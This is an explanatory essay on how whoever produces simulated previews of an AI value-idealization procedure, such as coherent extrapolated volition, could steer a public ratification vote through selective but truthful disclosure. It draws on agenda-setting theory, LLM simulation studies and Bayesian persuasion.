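# Selective previews and the power to steer a public vote on how an AI's values are set

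## What would the public vote on, and what is a preview?

A value-idealization procedure is a rule for working out what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better or reflected longer. Running the procedure produces values or plans, called its output, which an advanced AI can then act on. Such an AI might shape the future of everyone alive. One possible safeguard is a ratification vote, in which the public approves or rejects a procedure, or chooses one from a fixed menu, before anyone switches the AI on.

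Voters would have trouble judging a procedure from its description. "Do what humanity would want on reflection" sounds agreeable to almost everyone but gives little idea of what would happen next. A preview, meaning a published forecast or simulation of the procedure's output, would tell them more. But someone has to make the previews and choose which ones voters see, and that publisher could affect the result without lying or tampering with the ballot.

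### Why anyone would idealize values

The best-known procedure is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A does what Fred said without getting him what he wanted. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

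CEV applies the same idea to all of humanity. The AI would estimate "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", while also accounting for the traits people wish they did not have and how they would have developed in each other's company. It would act only where it could predict the answer with some confidence and where different people's extrapolated wishes agree. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone, on reflection, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and stay out of the choice of toppings. The same account reserves CEV for developers who are already extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target. CEV proposes a goal for an AI but leaves open how to build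 one that would pursue it.

The case against giving an AI today's stated values is that it would also get their mistakes, perhaps permanently. In the chapter *Choosing the criteria for choosing* of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) cites a survey in which 25.9% of professional philosophers leaned towards deontology (ethics built on duties), 23.6% towards consequentialism (ethics built on outcomes) and 18.2% towards virtue ethics. No theory has a majority, so most philosophers must be wrong. He adds that the law and moral custom of the American South fully supported slavery only about 150 years before he wrote, and that later generations will probably find comparable errors in present beliefs.

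Yudkowsky concedes early on that idealization has its own danger. He says people helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because humans predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protested. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI, but the worry remains when an AI makes the same claim. A ratification vote would supply some real consent, since people would at least have agreed to the method before the AI used it to reinterpret their wishes.

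### One idea, many procedures

CEV is a sketch with several settings left open, and anyone who wanted to run it would have to fill them in.

One setting is whose values go into the calculation. Yudkowsky starts from the people alive today. Bostrom asks about embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, the unborn, animals and digital minds. A commenter on the Arbital page lists five defensible rules: equal weight for each living person, equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, weight in proportion to present influence, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and weight for the people who would have existed in future generations. The main text on Arbital defends including only living humans as the simplest choice, and argues that they can include others later if, on reflection, they would want to. Bostrom is less sure that this fixes the omission.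 If the AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous group among those included could block protection for animals or digital minds that were left out.

A second setting is how far to extrapolate, which Yudkowsky calls "distance". At short distance, people would agree with their extrapolated wish as soon as someone explained it. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, their present selves would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would make it easier for distant selves to veto an action than to order one, because he thinks a warning that people will regret something needs less trust than an order nobody understands.

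The preview would also need a way to combine the wishes of people who disagree. Yudkowsky rejects a simple head count, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. Another option is to have the extrapolated people bargain, as in a model that Bostrom devised for weighing rival ethical theories. The outcome can then depend on technical details, such as what happens if bargaining fails. In the original version of the model, a lottery makes one participant dictator. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to this. If 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else. They would therefore give up the whole future to the 1% in return for not being harmed.

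Five answers on whose values count, three distances and two ways of combining people make 30 procedures, and a sponsor could describe any of them as "what humanity would want on reflection". Bostrom adds options outside this set, such as an AI that does whatever is morally right, or one that follows CEV only where that is morally permissible. He hopes that different versions of CEV would converge on much the same good outcome. If they do, a vote between them matters little, and so does the power to steer it. Yudkowsky allows that they may instead reach different stable endpoints, each best by its own standard. Nobody knows which is true, and voters could hardly find out without seeing some of the procedures' outputs.

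### Peeking at the outcome

Yudkowsky asks whether the programmers should "peek" at the result before they irrevocably start the AI, and responds by asking whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He says the future after superintelligence is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies people alive now, because things will get better.

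If that is right, a shocking scene is weak evidence against a procedure, even when the forecast is accurate. Opponents of any procedure would also have a true and shocking scene to publish. A single historical comparison can't support Yudkowsky's word "guaranteed", but the problem for a vote arises even if such scenes are only common in good futures.

Yudkowsky's tentative compromise is a Last Judge, someone the programmers choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome and returns one bit of information, 1 or 0. A judge who could send back comments could push the design towards personal taste, so Yudkowsky allows the judge only to let the result through or stop it. He also measures how much influence repeated checking gives the programmers. If they may run three different procedures and keep the one they like, they have log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence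 over the future, which he thinks is tolerable. Choosing among sixteen would give them four bits, and he says they should be extremely reluctant to do that.

Another reason to limit the number of tries comes from an Arbital note about projects that keep redefining CEV until an answer looks right. Repeated inspection selects for outputs that look good on inspection, even if nobody intends it, so the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden, rather than one without flaws.

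Refusing to look is also risky. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks building a CEV machine. If they preview the outcome, they see a future with no glorious deaths in battle and are tempted to override it. Without a preview, though, a fault in their code would turn their world into paperclips. Arbital suggests a severe version of the Last Judge, in which a volunteer views the output in a room rigged with explosives that go off if the volunteer rejects it, so the programmers learn nothing else about it.

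### Bostrom's oracle

Bostrom gives the fullest description of what a preview might contain. He supposes that the developers first build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and ask it what would happen if they ran code meant to implement CEV. The oracle might not predict the details, but its forecast would probably be better than any human's. It could make its answer easier to understand with pictures of the future and statistics on how many sentient beings will exist at different times and on their average, peak and lowest well-being. It could also offer intimate biographies of several randomly selected individuals, and point out features that the operator had not thought to ask about but would consider relevant once they came up.

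The main benefit of a preview is that if it shows a catastrophic future, the developers can scrap the code and try again. Bostrom sees three drawbacks. First, part of CEV's appeal is that opposed groups can each expect to win. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist might both accept it, each confident that better-informed people would share their view. A preview would show at least one of them to be wrong while there was still time to fight. Second, the sponsors of a more demanding moral procedure might back out on seeing the sacrifices it required. Third, people who could reject every future they disliked might end up with one that matched their present tastes too closely and left no room for surprise or growth.

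On balance he favours previewing, with a simple veto that the reviewer could use only a few times before the project ended. That seems right for the danger he has most in mind, because the drawbacks he lists, though serious, are minor compared with an unnoticed error that ruins everything.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom says who selects what the reviewer sees. Yudkowsky allows only one bit of information to leave the judge's room but sets no rule for what information enters. Bostrom's operator has tools for exploring the forecast, which helps, but the oracle still decides which features are relevant among those the operator hasn't asked about. To do that well, it must already understand what people would object to. If the developers failed to convey human values to the planned AI, they may have failed with the oracle too.

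The gap widens if the reviewer is the public, which neither of them proposes. A single operator with months to spare could go back and ask for the biographies of the worst-off, but millions of voters would mostly see what the publisher had chosen to simulate and release, a tiny sample from a future that might contain billions of lives. The nearest thing to a vote in this literature is on Arbital, where the extrapolated selves of the project's contributors give an up-or-down verdict on the CEV of everyone. This avoids the problem because those simulated selves would know far more than any real electorate, and nobody would need to show them a selection.

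### Controlling the ballot and controlling what voters know

Agenda-setting power is influence over a collective decision that comes from controlling voters' options, or what voters know about them, and not from casting votes. The classic model of control over options was published by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal in 1978 in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In the model, an official proposes a level of public spending, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed in advance.

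Suppose the median voter, whose side wins under majority rule, wants a school budget of 100 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the fallback is 60, that voter will accept any budget from 60 to 140, since 140 is no further from 100 than 60 is. An official who wants the largest possible budget will propose 140, or slightly less to avoid a tie. With a fallback of 20, the official can get 180. In general, if the voter's ideal budget is *m* and the fallback *q* is below it, the official can get 2*m* − *q*, which exceeds the ideal by as much as the fallback falls short of it. If the fallback is exactly 100, the official can get no more than 100.

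Voters in this model know exactly what they are voting on, and they approve a budget they think is too large because the alternative is worse. A publisher of previews, by contrast, cannot change the procedure on the ballot or the consequence of rejecting it, and controls only what voters know about the procedure's output.

A ratification vote could involve both kinds of power, because someone also has to decide the fallback, which is what happens if the public says no. Yudkowsky writes that anyone can stop the project before the final step and leave humanity no worse off. In the same essay, he expects a careless project to destroy the world if a careful one does not arrive first. A voter who believes the second statement faces a very bad fallback and should accept a good deal of risk. Arbital's scheme is meant to remove this pressure by deleting from the simulated contributors any thought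 that the fallback might be better, which nobody can do to real voters. The simulated contributors then judge only whether the output is too horrible to allow.

### Belief and the approval threshold

A small example puts the two kinds of power on one scale. Say that a voter scores an acceptable output at 100, an unacceptable one at 0, and the fallback at 60. If *p* is the probability that the output is acceptable, a yes is worth 100*p* on average and a no is worth 60. The voter should say yes when *p* is at least 0.6. That figure is the approval threshold, written *t*: the lowest probability of an acceptable output at which this voter votes yes. With *g*, *b* and *r* for the values of the good output, the bad output and the fallback,

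*t* = (*r* − *b*) / (*g* − *b*).

The prior is the probability a voter gives to the output being acceptable before seeing a preview, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose the prior is 0.4, so the voter says no without further information. The publisher then releases one preview, whatever it shows, and voters know how reliable it is. Acceptable outputs yield a reassuring preview 90% of the time, and unacceptable ones 30% of the time. In 100 such situations, 40 outputs would be acceptable, and 36 of those would look reassuring. Of the 60 unacceptable outputs, 18 would also look reassuring. So 36 of the 54 reassuring previews come from acceptable outputs, which raises the posterior to about 0.67, and a voter who sees one says yes. Only 4 of the 46 alarming previews come from acceptable outputs, which lowers the posterior to about 0.09.

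The same preview affects voters differently. A voter with the same prior and a threshold of 0.7 votes no whatever the preview shows. A voter with a threshold of 0.3 would vote yes without the preview, and only an alarming one would change that.

Someone with power over the ballot could get the first voter to vote yes without a preview, by making the outcome of rejection worth 30 instead of 60. The threshold for voting yes would then drop to 0.3, below the voter's prior of 0.4. The publisher gets the same vote by raising the voter's belief while leaving the threshold unchanged. In this example, the publisher had to release the preview whatever it showed, but real publishers would choose what to simulate and what to release.

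### What developers have asked the public so far

Nobody has held a public vote on a value-idealization procedure. Developers write the documents that describe their models' intended values, and their consultations with the public are not binding. Anthropic's staff did the main work on the document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Claude's Constitution*, published in January, lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks outside reviewers.

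The exercise that looked most like a ballot took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the resulting set shared about half its values with the company's own.

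The exercises of 2025 and 2026 have been larger, but they collect opinions and don't decide anything. In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 64% feared job losses from AI and 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes. In December 2025, Anthropic also invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer. Nearly 81,000 people from 159 countries took part, and Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the results. A proposal from outside the companies comes closer to collective decision-making. Hélène Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI developers and national governments, though it would address the pace of development and not a procedure for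 setting an AI's values.

OpenAI came closest to showing people previews. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged examples of behaviour without reading the whole Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the exercise suggested, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final wording with the participants.

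Some of the 80% agreement may come from the ranking model's earlier training. OpenAI notes that the model had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and it lists this among the study's limitations: "The prompts we pre-selected for input shaped the feedback".

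## What does whoever makes the previews get to choose?

Suppose voters must approve or reject a hypothetical procedure called the Long Assembly. It would interview 10,000 adults, build a simulated version of each, have these simulated people debate for the equivalent of ten years, and merge their final views into a plan for an AI to follow. The ballot describes the procedure in one paragraph. Only one publisher has the computing power to simulate it, and that publisher must make many choices before voters see a preview.

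### Which version to simulate

One paragraph describing the Long Assembly leaves out what the interviewers ask, what the simulated people read and how their views become one plan. The publisher has to choose these details, so it simulates only one of many possible versions. On a ballot with several procedures, the publisher would also decide which ones to simulate. Voters would notice if an option had no preview. If the publisher released its full specification, they could find out which version it had simulated, but not which versions it had tried and dropped.

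The rule for merging people's views can change the result. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three AI models two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. In one case, the first person rated option C 1 and option D 4, while the second rated them 9 and 4. C has the higher total, but D leaves neither person below 4. Du did not specify in the prompts whether to maximize the total or protect the less satisfied person. In 600 invented cases where those rules led to different options, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest total in 95.5% of its recommendations, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 59.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 43.9%. When Du named the rule, the models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. Stating the rule in the ballot text would therefore remove this source of variation, and voters could check whether the text states it.

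### Models, people and interviews

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) compared six models, most of them recent, with a South Korean panel that considered in 2017 whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, the researchers built 498 simulated citizens from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents. Before discussion, between 29% and 89% of the simulated citizens favoured resuming, depending on the model, compared with 57% of the real panel. After the simulated citizens read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six, a majority favoured halting construction under every model, whereas the real panel ended with 59% for resuming.

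The researchers then ran the debates again, but told each simulated citizen its real counterpart's initial answer. Five of the six models now ended with a majority for resuming, mostly because the simulated citizens took the side they were told. A publisher could defend either design, though the two would produce opposite headlines. Leaving the original answers out gives simulated people more room to change their minds, and including them ties each one more closely to a real person.

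Small additions to the descriptions of simulated people can matter as much. In another test by Jang and colleagues, 76% of simulated citizens with only demographic details put renewable energy ahead of recycling technology. When each also had a short life history, the figure fell to 12%. In the human survey it was 51%. Across all eight questions, the average error was almost the same with the histories (31 percentage points) as without them (30), so a publisher could truthfully say the histories made little difference to accuracy. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a more consistent slant with older models. The more detail an AI wrote about simulated American voters, the more Democratic they became, until every state voted Democratic in a simulated 2024 election.

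Cummins (2025) searched the widest range of settings, in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*. Cummins used 252 combinations of model, randomness setting, personal detail and question format to simulate 85 people who had answered questions about racial preference and about whether people get what they deserve. Among the real people, the two attitudes had a correlation of 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 and averaged 0.21, close to the real figure. The full set of results would have given a fair picture, but someone who published only one could have reported a clear link in either direction.

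Publishing all the reactor simulations would not have made the preview accurate. All six models leaned the same way after debate, and their average of about 41% for resuming was far from the panel's 59%.

The Long Assembly also depends on interviews. Low and Duys's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes Habermolt, a public platform where AI agents interview their users and then deliberate for them. In one example, a parent considering a social media ban for under-15s leans towards it when asked about children's mental health online, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The example illustrates how the choice of question can affect the answer, but doesn't measure the effect. The agent also decides what to record and how to interpret a vague answer.

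There is less evidence that one interview predicts people better than another. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested AI-led interviews with 46 adults, who then answered 25 dilemmas. No part of the interview reliably helped a model predict their answers better than guessing what most other participants had said, and follow-up questions tailored to each person did no better than fixed ones. If the same is true of the Long Assembly, the publisher could choose among interview scripts without losing accuracy.

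Even if the publisher disclosed the model's name, the interview script and the instructions, voters could not work out from them what another reasonable choice would have produced. The experiments above also had real answers to compare with, but nobody has a record of what 10,000 people would think after ten years of debate.

### Seeds, reruns and the number of runs

Even with the version and settings fixed, a simulation can come out differently each time. A random seed is a number that determines the simulation's chance events, so changing it gives another possible run. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five AI agents debate 12 policy questions for 20 rounds. On the researchers' own hardware, exact reruns were identical, but rewording a question without changing its facts or options often changed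 the committee's decision. On commercial services, repeated runs with the same inputs diverged even with the randomness setting at zero. The models were mostly small or older, so newer ones may diverge by a different amount.

Replaying a published run could therefore show that the publisher had not invented the result, but not what similar runs would produce. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, replayed debates exactly and then slightly altered the model's internal state at chosen words. The text that followed changed in 604 of 5,120 trials where another word had been almost as likely as the one chosen, and in none of 2,560 trials where one word was clearly the most likely. They followed 15 of the altered debates to the end, and three reached a different decision. Because they chose debates whose text had already changed, this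 shows that tiny changes can alter an outcome but not how often they do.

Some of the variation might not be error. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that people who adjust their principles and judgements until the two fit together may reach any of several equally coherent positions. Two runs of the Long Assembly could then disagree without either being faulty.

Other choices matter little:

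- In most of the debates that Jang and colleagues simulated, groups ended in nearly the same place whether they had started united or evenly split. Hearing the other participants also made little difference to the average result in five of the six models.
- *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) includes a small replay of discussions among 20 people about AI in hiring. Two of its set-ups reproduced 34% and 35% of the convergence seen in the real groups.
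- Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, found that replacing the platform's ranking rule barely changed how practical or representative its group statements were. Telling a model to "be specific" when it wrote a statement directly from everyone's opinions had a much larger effect, raising one AI judge's score for practicality from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5.

A publisher could make a fragile preview look robust by varying only these stable settings. It might truthfully report that the result held across fifty changes to the ranking rule and starting group, but never vary the instructions.

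Suppose the publisher runs the Long Assembly six times, three with each merging rule, and changes only the seed between runs with the same rule. The scores below are invented and are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Merging rule | Average well-being | Well-being of the worst-off tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Highest total | 84 | 12 |
| Run 2 | Highest total | 79 | 9 |
| Run 3 | Highest total | 76 | 15 |
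| Run 4 | Protect the least satisfied | 70 | 31 |
| Run 5 | Protect the least satisfied | 66 | 35 |
| Run 6 | Protect the least satisfied | 61 | 28 |
| Today | | 55 | 20 |

Voters can't tell how many runs the publisher has hidden, and the more runs there are, the better the best one will look. The publisher also decides what counts as a run. If it blames a simulation's strange ending on a software fault, outsiders would need the records to check.

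### Two true previews of the same six runs

A publisher who wants a yes vote can write that average well-being is higher than today in all six simulations, and add the life story of a contented teacher from run 1. One who wants a no vote can write that in half the simulations the worst-off tenth live worse than today's worst-off tenth, and add the story of someone at the bottom of run 2. Both previews are true, and neither publisher has left out a run. If publishers can leave out runs, the first can make a stronger case by releasing only runs 4 to 6, which improve on today by both measures.

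Voters can see whether a preview gives an average, a worst case or a life story. But they cannot work out from an average alone how the worst-off fare, or tell from a life story alone whether it is typical, even if every detail comes straight from the simulation.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of this kind. Participants saw the average predicted support for a policy, along with three "featured" people whom the system had chosen for their different positions and relevant experience. They could read about these people's lives and listen to clips of their interviews. In a randomized experiment with 181 people, seeing the display made decisions seem more legitimate, even though every participant saw decisions go against their stated preferences. The experiment did not compare different choices of featured people, so it does not show how far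 a biased selection could sway participants.

Whoever makes the previews also chooses how to summarize the simulated debates. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, point out that summarizing means selecting views and grouping similar ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions from Americans and found that the models' summaries under-represented minority views. The order in which the models received the opinions also affected the summaries. A reader of a Long Assembly summary might learn that "some participants disagreed" without knowing whether that meant 2% or 30%.

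The publisher also chooses what to compare the procedure with. Rejecting the Long Assembly would not keep the world as it is today, so voters need to know what would happen without it. Suppose a forecast of that future gives an average of 68 and a worst-off score of 22. Runs 5 and 6 still beat today's average but fall below what people would have had by voting no. Voters can see that a preview compares the procedure with today, but they can't supply the missing forecast. That forecast would also come from a simulation whose settings the publisher would choose.

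Finally, the publisher decides who sees each preview and when. It could send different previews to different voters, who would find out only if they compared what they had received. It could also publish a reassuring run months before the vote and an alarming one the night before, when nobody has time to respond. Voters would know the publication date, but not how long the publisher had been holding the result. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, participants voted on each proposal before they saw its display. If they had seen the display first, it could have influenced their votes as well.

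### Nothing for an election observer to find

An election observer might find nothing to report, because officials use the menu they announced and count every vote correctly, and every published sentence matches a simulation. In Romer and Rosenthal's school-budget example, voters can see that the proposed budget is too large, but here the evidence that might change voters' minds is missing from both the ballot and the previews.

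The publisher's power is only partly hidden. Voters know that somebody chose the previews and may know what that publisher wants, but they don't know what other results the publisher had or could easily have produced.

### Selecting without meaning to

A publisher can steer a vote on purpose, or unintentionally through habit, cost or taste. It might use a familiar model and the usual settings out of habit. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that common methods of training AI on people's preferences already apply a voting rule, often unintentionally. Simulating 10,000 people for ten years is expensive, so the publisher may run a cheap model twice instead of several good ones a hundred times.

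The effect of the publisher's taste is harder to distinguish from deliberate selection. A publisher who sees an unpleasant future suspects a software fault, checks the code and runs the simulation again, but takes a pleasant future as a success and publishes it. Each decision is reasonable, but together they filter the results much as a deliberate choice would. This is a version of the risk Arbital describes, that a project will keep redefining CEV until the answer looks right.

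Choices made out of habit or because of cost do not necessarily favour the publisher, and could just as well make the Long Assembly look worse than it should. But they can push several publishers in the same direction. When Jang and colleagues used GPT-6-sol, the simulated groups tended to end up on the side that most of the simulated citizens had favoured before the debate. Rival publishers who all relied on that model might therefore produce similar previews and mistake the agreement for evidence that the previews are accurate.

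Deliberately selecting which previews to publish often leaves hidden runs that a leak or an investigation could uncover. A publisher who runs the Long Assembly once with the usual settings has no hidden runs and can truthfully swear that it has published everything. Someone who wants to steer the vote can also avoid leaving hidden runs by reading the research first and choosing a setting known to favor the result they want. In either case, the simulation that would have changed voters' minds may never have been run.

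## How can a true preview sway voters who know it was selected?

Selected previews can sway voters even if the voters know that the publisher wants a yes and discount the previews correctly. The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed how this can happen in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their model, a sender chooses what kind of evidence to produce and must report the result, whatever it is. The receiver knows what the sender chose and why, and updates her beliefs without error. In their main example, the sender still doubles his chance of getting the decision he wants.

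### The prosecutor and the judge

A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both start out believing that the probability of guilt is 0.3.

The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

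With no investigation, the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time. She would then be certain of guilt whenever she convicted, which is more certainty than the prosecutor needs. He can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation that also incriminates some innocent people.

Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that an incriminating result is right only half the time, but that is enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent.

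The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions. If the investigation incriminated 31 innocent people, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result would fall below 0.5, and he would lose all 60. He also has no reason to let a guilty defendant look innocent, since he would lose that conviction and make the incriminating result less convincing.

### One voter and one procedure

Suppose a publisher wants a single voter to approve the Long Assembly, whose output is either acceptable or unacceptable. The voter's prior probability *p* that the output is acceptable is below her approval threshold *t*, so without a preview she votes no. Before simulating anything, the publisher announces its preview policy, the rule for which preview it publishes in which circumstances.

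The best policy for the publisher has the same form as the prosecutor's investigation. It always gives a favourable preview when the output is acceptable, and gives one with some probability *q* when it isn't. After a favourable preview, the voter's posterior is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The publisher wants *q* as high as possible without pushing this posterior below *t*. Setting the posterior equal to *t* and solving for *q* gives

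*q* = *p*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *p*)).

The chance of approval is the chance of a favourable preview, which is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. Substituting for *q* turns this into *p* + *p*(1 − *t*)/*t*, or simply

*p* / *t*.

For a voter whose prior is 0.3, the results are:

| Approval threshold *t* | Possible loss as a multiple of possible gain | Chance of a favourable preview if the output is unacceptable | Chance of approval | Share of approvals that are mistaken |
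|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 14% | 40% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5% | 33% | 10% |

A preview that always revealed the truth would lead to approval 30% of the time in every row. The publisher's policy adds 30, 10 and about 3 percentage points, and all of these extra approvals go to unacceptable outputs. After a favourable preview, the posterior probability that the output is acceptable is exactly *t*, so a share 1 − *t* of approvals are mistakes.

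The second column follows from the earlier formula for the threshold, which can be written as *t* = *L* / (*L* + *G*), where *G* is what the voter gains over the fallback by approving an acceptable output and *L* is what she loses by approving an unacceptable one. A voter who thinks the loss would be 99 times the gain has a threshold of 0.99, and the publisher can raise her chance of approval only from 30% to 30.3%. A voter who fears the fallback has a lower threshold and is easier to steer, unless her threshold is already below her prior and she would vote yes anyway.

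The publisher can carry out such a policy without randomizing, by fixing how many years each preview covers. Suppose acceptable plans go well from the start, while 4/7 of unacceptable ones cause visible trouble within 20 years and the other 3/7 go wrong only later. A preview of the first 20 years will look good for every acceptable plan and for 3/7 of the unacceptable ones. This is the publisher's best policy in the table for a voter with a threshold of 0.5. Each preview is an accurate forecast, and the publisher can openly say that it stops after 20 years.

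### Why a warning would not help

A warning from the publisher that this kind of preview misses 3/7 of unacceptable outputs wouldn't change the voter's decision, because she already knew the policy and allowed for it in her posterior. A warning can help people who don't know the policy or forget about it, but the steering in this model doesn't depend on that ignorance.

On average, the voter does as well with the selected preview as she would with none. In the earlier example, an acceptable output was worth 100 to her, an unacceptable one 0 and the fallback 60, and she initially put the chance of an acceptable output at 40%. With no preview she votes no and gets 60. A preview that always revealed the truth would let her take the acceptable output 40% of the time and the fallback otherwise, for an average of 76. Under the publisher's best policy she votes yes two-thirds of the time, but 40%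 of those approvals are mistakes, which cancel out her gains from the correct ones and leave her average at 60.

So if real voters regularly do worse with previews than without them, the cause is probably something outside the model. Kamenica and Gentzkow draw the same conclusion about persuasion in general, and suggest that people it systematically harms may not be fully rational.

The voter could learn more from the publisher if she could commit in advance to how she would vote. If she could credibly promise to vote no unless a preview left her certain that the output was acceptable, the publisher would do best by revealing the truth, because anything less would get it no approvals. But the promise is hard to keep, because the publisher could offer a preview that raised her belief to slightly above her real threshold, and she would then do better to vote yes than to keep her word.

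### The limit set by Bayes' rule

A voter who updates correctly can't expect a preview to move her belief in a particular direction, because if she expected that, she should have moved it already. Her average posterior, weighted by how likely each preview is, must therefore equal her prior. With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the best policy produces a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

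This condition explains why no other policy can beat *p*/*t*. Suppose the voter approves with probability *A*. Her posterior is at least *t* whenever she approves, so approvals contribute at least *A* × *t* to her average posterior. That average is *p*, and posteriors can't be negative, so *A* can't exceed *p*/*t*. More runs, better graphics or a more moving life story can't raise this limit. Bayes' rule sets no other limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of posteriors with average *p*, some policy produces it.

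The publisher must therefore publish some unfavourable previews to make its favourable ones convincing. In the first row of the table, it must do so 40% of the time, and each unfavourable preview loses the vote. If it published a favourable preview whatever the output, the voter's belief would stay at 0.3 and she would vote no. A real publisher who would never release an unfavourable preview can't be relying on this mechanism. If its previews win votes, voters must be misjudging its policy or have started with wrong beliefs.

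### When the publisher gains nothing

A graph of the voter's chance of saying yes against her belief that the output is acceptable shows the same result. The graph stays at 0 for every belief below *t*, then jumps to 1. A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph, starting where belief and approval are both 0, would rise in a straight line to the top of the jump and then run flat. Mathematicians call this string the concave closure of the graph. Its height at the prior is the best chance of approval that any policy can achieve, which is again *p*/*t*. A policy can reach that height by splitting the prior into two posteriors, one at each end of the sloping part, because the average result lies on the line between them.

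The publisher gains wherever the string is above the graph. It gains nothing if the voter's prior is at or above *t*, because she would vote yes without a preview, or if the prior is 0, because no evidence can raise it.

An opponent who wants a no can gain only from voters who would otherwise say yes. The opponent's best policy is to issue an alarming preview for every unacceptable output and for some acceptable ones. By the same reasoning, this can raise the chance of rejection to (1 − *p*) / (1 − *t*). For a voter with a prior of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, that is 40%, twice the rate if the voter knew the truth.

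The jump in the graph matters, and a yes-or-no ballot creates it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who can fund a study to influence a politician. The politician sets a policy on a continuous scale, at the level she expects to be best for society. The lobbyist wants a weighted average of society's best level and a fixed extreme. He should fund a fully revealing study if society's best level has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less than half. A partly revealing study is never better than both, because the politician adjusts the policy smoothly in response to evidence and there is no threshold to push her past. A voter, however, can only approve or reject a procedure, so a small change in her belief can reverse her decision. An electorate whose members have many different thresholds responds more smoothly than one voter does.

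### Can the publisher bind itself?

The model assumes that the publisher can commit to a preview policy before it knows the results. Without commitment, a publisher who got an unfavourable result would want to replace it with a favourable one. A voter who expected this would ignore favourable previews, so the publisher could not sway her.

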